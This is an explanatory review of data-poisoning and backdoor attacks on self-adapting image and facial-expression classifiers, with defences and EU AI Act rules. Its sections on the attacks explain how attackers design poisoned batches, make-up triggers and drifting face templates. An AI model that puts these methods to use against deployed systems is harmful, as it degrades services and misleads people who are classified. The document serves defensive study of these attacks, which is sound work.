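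Poisoned images did less damage when they were mixed with ordinary ones. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 6.13 points when one image in ten was poisoned. When one in five was poisoned, TENT lost 2.9 points on uncorrupted images and between 4.9 and 11.6 points on three kinds of corrupted images.

Ordinary images also repaired much of the damage if they came afterwards. DUA scored 66.17% on blurred pictures after 500 poisoned images followed by 500 ordinary ones, almost the same as with only 50 poisoned images (66.60%). It scored 44.43% when the 500 poisoned images came last. The ordinary images had the same kind of blur as the test images, so a more varied stream might repair less. Cong and colleagues accept that recovery is inevitable under their attacks, but note that a temporary drop in accuracy could still cause an accident.

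They also tried four defences on the TTT network. Three of them change each image before the network receives it, by reducing the number of brightness levels, compressing the file, or resizing and padding the picture at random. None of the three stopped the fall in accuracy. The poison may have been too strong, since each pixel could change by up to 32 levels in 255, four times the common limit of 8. Reducing an image to 16 levels leaves steps of 17 between them, so a change of 32 survives.

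The fourth defence, adversarial training, stopped poisoned images from lowering the network's accuracy, although the network was less accurate to begin with and each pass of training took about 13 times as long. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that none of the four defences was effective.

### A less privileged attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that early experiments exaggerated the danger. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could send all the poisoned images before any ordinary image arrived. Wu and colleagues' attack required the attacker to know the model's current weights and see other users' images. An attacker is unlikely to have either advantage against an online service.

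The attacker in Su and colleagues' tests has the model's original weights, which is plausible because many services start from a public model. The attacker can't see the updated weights or anyone else's images, and has to send poisoned images between other people's batches.

The attack starts with a copy of the released model. After each poisoned batch, the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the service's answers, so that it roughly keeps up with the changing target, and then uses it to design the next batch. A penalty keeps the poisoned images' internal statistics close to those of the unaltered originals. Without it, the network would process poisoned and ordinary images quite differently, and what it learned from the poison might not affect its answers on ordinary images.

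Su and colleagues designed two kinds of poisoned image. A "spread" image makes the model divide its confidence equally among all the wrong labels. A "confident" image makes the model give high confidence to one particular wrong label, which helps the image avoid being filtered out by methods that ignore uncertain predictions. The table gives error rates in percent on ordinary users' images from CIFAR-10-C. The "older attack" is Cong and colleagues' attack on TENT, adapted to the new conditions.

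| Adaptation method | No attack | Older attack | Spread | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 33.8 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 23.4 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

A frozen network had an error rate of 43.8%. Error rates stayed far below that under every attack for CoTTA and for ROID, which keeps blending the original weights back into the adapted ones.

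Su and colleagues conclude that adapting models are more robust than earlier work suggested. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID but not for TENT. Under the tougher conditions, the older attack raised TENT's error rate by only 14 points, but the new one raised it by 54. An operator who reads only the general conclusion could choose TENT, which misclassifies three images in four under the new attack.

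Keeping the updated weights secret gave TENT no protection. When the attacker could use the current weights, the spread attack produced an error rate of 73.6%, slightly lower than with the copy. An attacker who never updated the copy and left out the penalty still produced an error rate of 63.0%.

These conditions still favor the attacker. Half of all the images were poisoned, and each pixel could change by up to 30% of the full brightness range, or about 76 levels out of 255. A person looking at these images would probably notice something wrong. TENT's 73.9% is therefore not a good estimate of what one dishonest customer among many could achieve.

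The results also vary between image collections. On ImageNet-C, the worst attack raised ROID's error rate from 53.4% to 59.9% and CoTTA's from 63.0% to 68.8%. TENT's error rate reached 78.0%, still below the frozen network's 82.1%.

Adapting to images altered to fool a model doesn't necessarily harm the model. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's error rate without any attack was 60.3%, worse than the frozen network's 46.2%. Images designed to look like a wrong class lowered TENT's error rate to 33.9%, perhaps because they slowed an adaptation that was already failing.

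To find out what protects the stronger methods, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation, as in TENT, and added safeguards one at a time. Ignoring uncertain predictions cut the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% under the spread attack, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the confident attack. They then trained the model to give the same answer for randomly altered copies of each image, which cut the rates to 20.1% and 24.0%. Averaging the model's weights slowly over time lowered the rates to 19.8% and 20.2%, close to TENT's 19.7% without an attack.

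### Resubmitting the model's own mistakes

An attacker can do damage with unaltered images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model except the labels it returns. The attacker has a set of labelled pictures, picks one class as the victim and sends pictures of that class. Whenever the model mislabels one, the attacker sends it again in later batches.

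Many adaptation methods train on randomly cropped, recoloured or flipped copies of each image, using the model's own prediction as the label. If that prediction is wrong, the model learns the wrong label for similar images too. The decision boundary then moves into the victim class, so the model misclassifies more images from that class, and the attacker has more mislabelled images to resubmit.

Hoang and colleagues ran this attack for 500 batches of 64 images corrupted with noise. The table shows error rates in percent, averaged over the classes, the run and ten choices of victim class.

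| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 72.9 | 72.9 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| EATA | 29.5 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 42.5 |
| RMT | 28.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 41.6 |
| ROID | 28.4 | 37.2 | 28.9 | 47.3 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 | 47.0 | 36.3 | 46.2 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 | 58.7 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
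| TRIBE | 45.4 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, every adapting model remained much more accurate than the frozen one under attack. On CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen model handled the noise much better, all seven adapting models were less accurate than it under attack, though CoTTA was less accurate even without one. Adaptation had less room to improve accuracy there, so a smaller loss was enough to make it harmful.

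ROID's error rate rose by 9 points on the first collection and 18 on the second. In Su and colleagues' main CIFAR-10-C test, no attack raised ROID's error rate by more than 3 points. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hoang and colleagues' attacker filled the stream for the whole run, leaving no ordinary images to help the model recover. But the contrast suggests that a method can resist designed noise and still become less accurate by learning from its own repeated mistakes.

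Randomly altered copies protected models from Su and colleagues' altered images, probably because cropping and recolouring disrupt a carefully designed pattern of pixels. But Hoang and colleagues' images contain no such pattern, and the copies only helped to spread the error. Among the loss functions Hoang and colleagues compared, those that used altered copies were more vulnerable.

This attack is the closest of these to ordinary repeated exposure. An adapting classifier that sees the same painted smile every day could train on one mistake thousands of times, and Hoang and colleagues point out that users could trigger the problem by accident. But an accidental stream would normally also include many faces that the model labels correctly, which should slow the drift.

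### Hidden triggers and shared updates

More recent attacks are designed to avoid attention. A service that suddenly labels most faces "angry" will prompt an investigation, but one that makes mistakes only for certain people may not. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack meant to make a model give a chosen label only to images that carry a trigger, such as a small printed patch. The attacker doesn't see other users' images but must get some altered images into the same batch as those with the trigger.

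The attacker's images shift the batch statistics used in batch normalisation so that the trigger pushes an image containing it towards the chosen label. The attack is also designed to keep predictions on images without the trigger close to normal.

On CIFAR-10-C, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 79% to 96% of images with the trigger, compared with about 3% without the attack. The rate depended on the trigger and on which of five adaptation methods the model used. Su and colleagues' attack, adapted to the same task, succeeded on 23% to 61%. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who only counted labels would probably miss the attack.

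Nguyen and Nguyen also tested slow weight averaging, one of the safeguards in Su and colleagues' tests. The averaging cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. When the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the pictures, the rate rose to about 41%, still below the rate without the safeguard.

These percentages are success rates on marked images. They don't measure how much accuracy other users lose, and they don't show lasting harm. The attack also requires the marked image to be in the same batch as the attacker's pictures. A service that processes images one at a time, or a transformer that normalises each image separately, would not mix them in this way.

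An attacker can affect people outside the batch if devices share model updates. In federated adaptation, each phone adjusts its own copy of a model and sends the changes to a server, which averages them and returns the result to all the phones. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls one such device and sees only the shared model.

The attacker estimates the other devices' contribution from past changes in the shared model, predicts the next average and designs poisoned images to make it worse. If 20 devices count equally, the attacker supplies only 5% of each average, but can do so repeatedly. The server may reject unusually large changes, so the attacker keeps the poisoned changes within a normal size. Iftee and colleagues report that compromised devices can substantially lower accuracy on corrupted-image benchmarks. These tests, like those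 of the other attacks, did not use faces.

### Poisoned training data

A model that never adapts in use can still learn from poisoned images when its developer retrains it. The attacker adds images, usually with wrong labels, to the training set. Training then uses each image many times, whereas an adapting model typically learns from each image once.

Anyone can upload a picture and tag it "happy", so an attacker can get images into datasets built from internet searches. How well this works depends on who assigns the final label. A false tag could have become a label in FER2013, which relied on search terms, but would not have been enough in AffectNet, where annotators judged the faces. If an operator retrains a classifier on its own pseudo-labels, the attacker only has to send faces that the classifier already gets wrong.

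If poison lowers accuracy in general, the developer may notice the drop on held-out photographs. A backdoor avoids this drop. The attacker puts the same trigger on a small share of the training faces and gives all of them one label. The model learns to give that label to faces with the trigger and classifies other faces normally.

As a made-up example, suppose 150 of 15,000 training faces wear the same unusual eye makeup and are labeled "happy", whatever their expression. None of the held-out faces wears it, so test accuracy stays at 85%. In use, the classifier may label an angry person with that makeup as happy.

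*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) used makeup as a trigger. Software transferred a makeup style onto training photographs, and the poisoned model then linked that style to a chosen identity. The experiment tested face recognition rather than expression classification. It suggests that a subtle, natural-looking style can serve as a trigger, and that a person checking the data would find it harder to spot than a coloured square. It doesn't show that ordinary makeup harms a model, because the attacker deliberately paired one style with one label.

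### Face templates that drift

Some identity systems update themselves without changing the network. They store a template for each user, such as an average of earlier photographs, and add each new photograph they accept. The template can then adapt as the user ages or grows a beard, but an attacker can also shift it in small steps.

In a simplified example, the user's face is at position 0 on a line and the attacker's is at 3. The system accepts any face within 1 of the template, which starts at 0, and each accepted face moves the template a fifth of the way towards it. The system would reject the attacker's own face at first, but the attacker can present an artificial face at 1, which moves the template to 0.2. The next artificial face is at 1.2, and so on. After six such faces the system rejects the real user, and after ten the template is at 2, close enough for the system to accept the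 attacker's own face.

Now suppose the real user logs in after each of the attacker's attempts. Each login pulls the template a fifth of the way back towards 0, so it never passes 1 and the attacker never gets in. So ordinary inputs between the poisoned ones can stop this attack completely, whereas they only weakened the attacks on TENT.

*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated gradual attacks of this kind on a face-matching method that predates deep learning. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) extended the idea to deep networks. In the second paper, the attacker presents a series of faces intermediate between their own and the victim's, and tries to keep the number of rejected attempts low. Both studies measure whether an impostor gets accepted, so their success rates can't be read as the accuracy an expression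 classifier would lose.

The closest equivalent among the expression classifiers that Turnbull and colleagues tested is T3A, which stores a prototype for each label. An attacker could try to pull the "happy" prototype towards neutral faces by submitting a series of ever weaker smiles, though none of these studies tested this. Because all users share the prototypes, a successful attack would affect everyone's results.

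### The missing test on expressions

None of these poisoning studies tested an expression classifier. A direct test could start with a model trained on FERPlus and let it adapt to RAF-DB faces. The 12,271 training faces in RAF-DB's standard subset would provide a long stream, and its 3,068 test faces could be held out to measure the damage.

Researchers would run several copies of the model on the same ordinary faces and add something different to each stream:

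- more ordinary faces, as a control
- faces with paint or masks, not chosen to cause errors
- objects that look like faces
- faces that the model has already mislabelled
- faces altered on purpose with a substitute model

The added images should make up 1%, 10% and 50% of the stream in separate runs. They should go through a face detector first, because a noisy picture that the detector rejects can't poison the model. The runs should cover several adaptation methods, because TENT and CoTTA behaved so differently, and should include both a batch-normalised network and a transformer.

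After every few hundred images, the researchers would freeze a copy of each model and test it on the held-out RAF-DB faces and on FERPlus test faces, which resemble the original training data. After the last of the added images, they would show the models only ordinary faces to see how quickly accuracy recovered. At about 80% accuracy, a test on 3,068 faces has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a loss as large as Cong and colleagues' 6.13 points would be easy to detect. Detecting smaller losses on rare expressions would require more faces.

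Operators would find it especially useful to know the difference between the second and fifth streams. If painted faces did almost as much harm as faces designed by an attacker, a theatre or carnival could damage an adapting classifier without any attacker.

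## How can a system detect unfamiliar inputs and protect its updates?

A system can limit the harm from unfamiliar images by refusing them before labelling them and, if it adapts, by controlling what the model learns from the images it accepts. It gives each image a detection score, which should be higher for unfamiliar images than for ordinary faces, and refuses any image that scores above a set threshold.

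### Four detection scores

The cheapest score comes from the maximum probability, the share that softmax gives to the top label:

score = 1 − max q(k)

The actor with a relaxed face and a painted smile got 62% for happy, so his score is 0.38. An ordinary faint smile with 2 for happy and 0 for the other six labels gets 55% and a score of 0.45, so the system would refuse it before the actor's.

Energy uses the raw scores before softmax:

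E = −ln Σ exp(z(k))

Energy keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. The faint smile has an energy of −2.6. An image that scores −8 for happy and −10 for the rest also gets 55% from softmax, but its energy is 7.4, which marks it as much less familiar. Energy therefore helps when all the raw scores for an unfamiliar image are low. Paint that raises one of the scores makes the image seem more familiar. The actor's scores were 3 for happy, 2 for neutral and 0 for the rest, which gives an energy of −3.5, so he still seems more familiar than the faint smile.

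Feature distance uses the list of numbers g that the network computes just before its final layer. The developer calculates the average list c(k) for the training faces with each label, and the standard deviation σ(i) of each number around these averages. A new image's score is its distance from the nearest average:

D = the smallest value, over the labels k, of Σ (g(i) − c(k, i))² / σ(i)²

If an image differs from the nearest average by 3 in each of two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the first adds 9 to the distance and the second adds 1. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. Gupta and Dobs did not test expression classifiers, but their results suggest that feature distance might work well on sockets and car fronts.

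The fourth score needs an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks learned the same labels for ordinary faces, but nothing made them agree on unfamiliar images. Their disagreement is

disagreement = H(mean q) − mean H(q)

where H is the entropy of a prediction. Suppose two networks both give a face 50% fear and 50% surprise. The averaged prediction and the individual ones all have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0. On another image, one network is certain of fear and the other of surprise. The average is again 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. The first face is ambiguous, and the second image is probably unfamiliar. An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much computing as one.

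### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Researchers usually summarise how well a detection score works by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that the system catches against the share of ordinary ones that it wrongly refuses, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. If two unfamiliar images score 0.3 and 0.5 and three ordinary faces score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

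The operator still has to choose a threshold. Lowering it catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more ordinary faces. The table shows this trade-off for two detectors, assuming that scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Ordinary faces refused | Unfamiliar images missed, AUROC 0.70 | Unfamiliar images missed, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 43% |
| 20% | 54% | 17% |
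| 50% | 23% | 3% |

Unfamiliar images are also usually rare. If 10 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 that refuses 20% of ordinary faces will refuse 198 ordinary faces and about 5 of the unfamiliar images.

### Detection on corrupted faces

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested disagreement among an ensemble of expression classifiers. They trained five transformers on FERPlus and applied eleven kinds of corruption to its test faces, each at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, a single network's accuracy fell from 0.851 to 0.608 and its calibration error rose to 0.269. Disagreement was the best score for detecting these images, but its AUROC averaged only 0.699 over five main kinds of corruption, compared with 0.663 for a single network's maximum probability.

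Disagreement beat maximum probability by 0.111 on pixelated faces and 0.077 on noisy ones, but did worse by 0.042 when a block covered the centre of the face. Of the five corruptions, the block is the most like a mask, so the ensemble may be least useful on covered faces.

On 176 images that FERPlus annotators marked as non-faces, disagreement did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.754. On RAF-DB faces it scored 0.538, close to chance. Inoshita and Ueno call this selectivity desirable, because RAF-DB differs from FERPlus much less than noisy pictures do. But accuracy on RAF-DB was about 0.71, about 14 points lower than on FERPlus, so an operator relying on disagreement would have had almost no warning of the drop.

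An operator who only wants fewer wrong answers may not need an ensemble. Averaged over all possible refusal rates, the error rate on the images the system answered was 7.3% when it used maximum probability to decide which images to refuse, and 8.6% when it used disagreement.

### Ambiguous expressions and unfamiliar images

When annotators disagree about a clear photograph, "fear or surprise" is a more useful answer than a refusal. Inoshita and Ueno therefore use two thresholds. Their system refuses an image if its networks disagree strongly. If they don't, but the individual networks are uncertain on average, it reports the face as ambiguous. It gives all other faces a single label.

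The two measures overlap heavily. Disagreement among FERPlus's annotators had a correlation of 0.66 with the networks' average uncertainty and 0.59 with the ensemble's disagreement, even though the second measure should respond only to unfamiliar images.

This overlap limits what the thresholds can achieve. At a setting that refused 70% of corrupted images, the system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, compared with 9.8% for maximum probability. Inoshita and Ueno present this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but refusing 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. Every score they report for this combined task is below 0.5, including those of a version that learned from several measures at once, so the system still tends to treat an ambiguous face as more suspicious than a corrupted one.

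Another approach is to train on annotators' individual votes. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, used video clips with ten votes each. Clips with votes of 6–2–2 and 10–0–0 have the same majority label, but annotators disagreed only about the first. The model outputs a positive number α(k) for each label k. Dividing each number by their total, S, gives that label's share, and a small S indicates weak evidence.

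A loss that compares only the shares can't train the model to produce a sensible S. For votes of 1, 2 and 7, outputs of (1, 2, 7) and (10, 20, 70) get the same loss. Wang and colleagues instead use the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the exact vote counts. The two outputs then have losses of 2.89 and 2.23, so raising S lowers the loss where the model's shares reliably match people's votes.

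Their system then computes a weighted total of four signals: the predicted disagreement among annotators, the weakness of the evidence (7/S), changes in the prediction between parts of the clip, and poor image quality. It gives no answer for a clip if the total is too high. A clear clip of an ambiguous expression can still get an answer, because only one of the signals is high.

When the researchers tested the system on another collection, it refused 41% of clips showing four expressions absent from its training and 14% of clips showing the seven it knew. It still labeled the other 59% of the unfamiliar clips, for which it had no correct label. The four signals also improved only slightly on softmax confidence. When each method refused the most doubtful fifth of the clips from the original collection, the error rate on the rest was 19.4% with the four signals and 21.5% with softmax confidence.

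### Open-set expression recognition

Open-set recognition means rejecting expressions that a classifier wasn't trained to recognize. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on photographs in *Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition*. They left one expression out of a network's training and checked whether a score could pick out faces showing it.

Maximum probability did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.497 on RAF-DB and 0.424 on FERPlus. Zhang and colleagues point out that all faces look much alike, so an unknown expression closely resembles the known ones. That could explain the near-chance result on RAF-DB, but not the below-chance result on FERPlus, where the network tended to be more confident about unknown expressions than known ones. The best of three existing open-set methods reached 0.749 on RAF-DB.

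The researchers' own method relies on the scatter in a classifier's wrong labels for an unknown expression. If surprise is missing from the training data, the classifier labels some surprised faces happy, others angry and others sad. The method collects these labels for a whole set of images and trains two new networks on them. Each network selects the most cleanly labelled images for the other. Scattered labels are hard to learn, so faces with the unknown expression keep a high loss, which serves as the detection score. The average AUROC was 0.909 on RAF-DB and 0.882 on FERPlus.

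Even with a score this good, choosing a threshold is difficult. On the usual reading of the RAF-DB results, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known faces also accepted 55% of the unknown ones, compared with 92% when maximum probability was used as the score.

The AUROC was lower in harder cases, at 0.771 for compound expressions, which mix two basic ones, and 0.674 for contempt in AffectNet, which has noisy labels.

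The method normally needs a collection of the unknown images before it can learn to detect them, but a version trained once and then used on single images still averaged an AUROC of 0.883. The method also works better when the classifier gives the unknown images varied labels. When the researchers labelled every surprised face "happy" instead of using the classifier's own labels, the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.803. Painted smiles in a theatre might cause the same problem, since a classifier would probably call most of them happy. The experiments used only human faces, so they don't show how well the method would detect sockets or car fronts.

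### Filtering and limiting updates

An adapting system can also use a detection score to choose which images to learn from. Some methods skip images whose predictions have high entropy. Suppose the limit is 40% of the maximum for seven labels, or 0.78. The actor's prediction had an entropy of 1.17, so the system would skip his image. If thicker paint raised his happy score from 3 to 5, the entropy would fall to 0.37 and the system would train on the mistake. Entropy filters remove only uncertain errors, so they helped little against Su and colleagues' poisoned inputs, which produced confident predictions.

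A frozen copy of the model should filter the inputs. An adapting model can become confident about noise, as TENT did in Gong and colleagues' tests, and a filter based on that model would then start to accept the noise.

Another safeguard limits how far the weights can move, as EATA and ROID do. In the earlier TENT example, each batch of painted faces raised the happy score by 0.05 relative to neutral, and an ordinary neutral face with a margin of 1 changed label after 21 batches. Suppose the system now moves the weights a tenth of the way back to their original values after every batch, and the scores change in proportion. The shift then settles at

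0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.45

and the neutral face keeps its label however long the paint continues. If the weights move back by only a hundredth, the limit is 4.95, and the face changes label after 23 batches instead of 21. A strong pull towards the original weights also restricts useful adaptation.

### Resets and what they discard

A reset returns some or all of the adapted weights to their values at release. RDumb resets everything at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 batches. In March 2026, Lim and colleagues proposed an adaptive scheme that resets a model only if its predictions become too concentrated on a few labels. It first averages the raw scores over a batch, applies softmax to get shares p(k), and computes

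C = Σ p(k) · ln p(k)

For seven labels, C ranges from −1.95, if the shares are equal, to 0, if one label has the entire share. The system keeps a running average of C and triggers a reset when the current value exceeds that average. The average starts high so that the model has time to adapt before its first reset.

The scheme also resets more layers the further C is above its average. It starts with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. In a network with 15 layers, a reset of one half restores the last eight.

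The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet photographs with slowly changing corruptions, at three levels of difficulty. The photographs show objects, not faces.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over fixed resets on the hardest stream. This figure is relative. The absolute gain was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 points on the other two streams.

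A fixed reset discards everything the model has learned since release, including adaptation that was helping. In one test, accuracy dropped from 36.91% to 34.00% at a single change of corruption. An adaptive reset discards only what the last layers learned. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most back towards an average of their earlier adapted values. Keeping the earlier layers accounts for much of the benefit. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the hardest stream fell from 21.36% to 15.99% when the researchers made every adaptive reset a full one.

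A camera at a wedding could trigger a false alarm, because a batch full of real smiles also concentrates the predictions on one label. Lim and colleagues found that the extra resets from such false alarms improved accuracy on object images, since a batch dominated by one class is a poor basis for an update. But with only seven labels and long runs of similar expressions, an expression classifier might reset so often that it hardly adapts.

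### Rollback against known faces

Detection scores and resets work without correct labels, so neither shows for certain whether the model has become worse. An operator can measure accuracy directly with a fixed set of labelled ordinary faces that the model never trains on. After every few hundred updates, the system tests a copy of the model on these faces. If accuracy has fallen too far, the system restores the last version that passed. The restored version must include the weights and any stored normalisation statistics, label prototypes and teacher network.

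The size of the set determines how small a loss the operator can detect. Suppose it contains 700 faces, 100 for each expression, and harmless updates turn about 35 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy then has a standard error of √35 / 700, or about 0.8 points, so a limit of 2.5 points would seldom cause a false alarm. A single expression would have about 5 of those changes, giving a standard error of √5 / 100, or 2.2 points. To keep false alarms as rare, the limit would have to be nearly 7 points, so accuracy on fear alone could fall by several points without being noticed.

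The system should compare each version's accuracy with the accuracy at release. If it compares each version only with the one before, an attacker can lower accuracy by 2 points between checks without ever reaching the 2.5-point limit. After ten checks, the model would be 20 points worse. A comparison with the release accuracy would reveal the attack at the second check.

There seem to be no published tests of rollback on adapting expression classifiers, so it isn't clear how often rollback would stop useful adaptation on a new camera. The stored faces may also become a poor sample of the people whose faces the system now classifies.

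### Which safeguards would stop a patient attacker?

An attacker can send unremarkable images for months without triggering any alarm. Freezing the model prevents this attack, as long as nobody later retrains it on the stored images. If the system has to adapt, the operator can keep separate adapted weights for each customer and never mix customers' images in a batch, so that an attacker can damage only their own copy. A method like TENT changes few parameters, so storing these copies need not take much space.

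Rolling the model back when its test score falls too far below its score at release limits the total loss of accuracy on the kinds of face in the test set. A strong pull towards the original weights limits drift. Regular full resets make an attacker start again, which defeats any attack that takes longer than the interval between resets. But Cong and colleagues' attack on DUA needed only ten noisy images right after release, and a reset that also restarted DUA's update schedule would make the model just as vulnerable again.

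Filters are weaker because an attacker can send images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. In Cong and colleagues' tests, simple changes to the images, such as compression, failed against strong poisoning, but adversarial training worked.

Adaptive resets would probably miss an attack that makes the model confuse fear with surprise in both directions, since the overall mix of labels stays the same. The step that restores important weights could also bring back some of the harmful changes, because it uses an average of weights learned during the attack. This is an inference from the method's design.

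Even a good rollback test misses a hidden trigger, because the model stays accurate on ordinary faces. If the attack works only through a shared batch, as Nguyen and Nguyen's does, testing the stored faces in their own batch won't reveal it. Keeping different customers' images in separate batches would prevent this attack.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, regardless of how good a system's safeguards are. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

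Annex III of the Act classes most other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, along with lie detectors for police and border authorities. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, and security measures must address poisoning and adversarial examples.

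Robustness also covers failures that don't involve an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital's new X-ray machine, which produces images unlike those in the training data. A summary by Better Regulation describes a duty to eliminate or reduce feedback loops from biased outputs in systems that keep learning after sale. A classifier that trains on its own pseudo-labels could easily create such a loop.

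Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require tests with painted faces or car fronts. Technical standards are meant to supply such detail, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate rule.

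Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that the duty to inform people took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. Organisations that use emotion recognition must now tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime.
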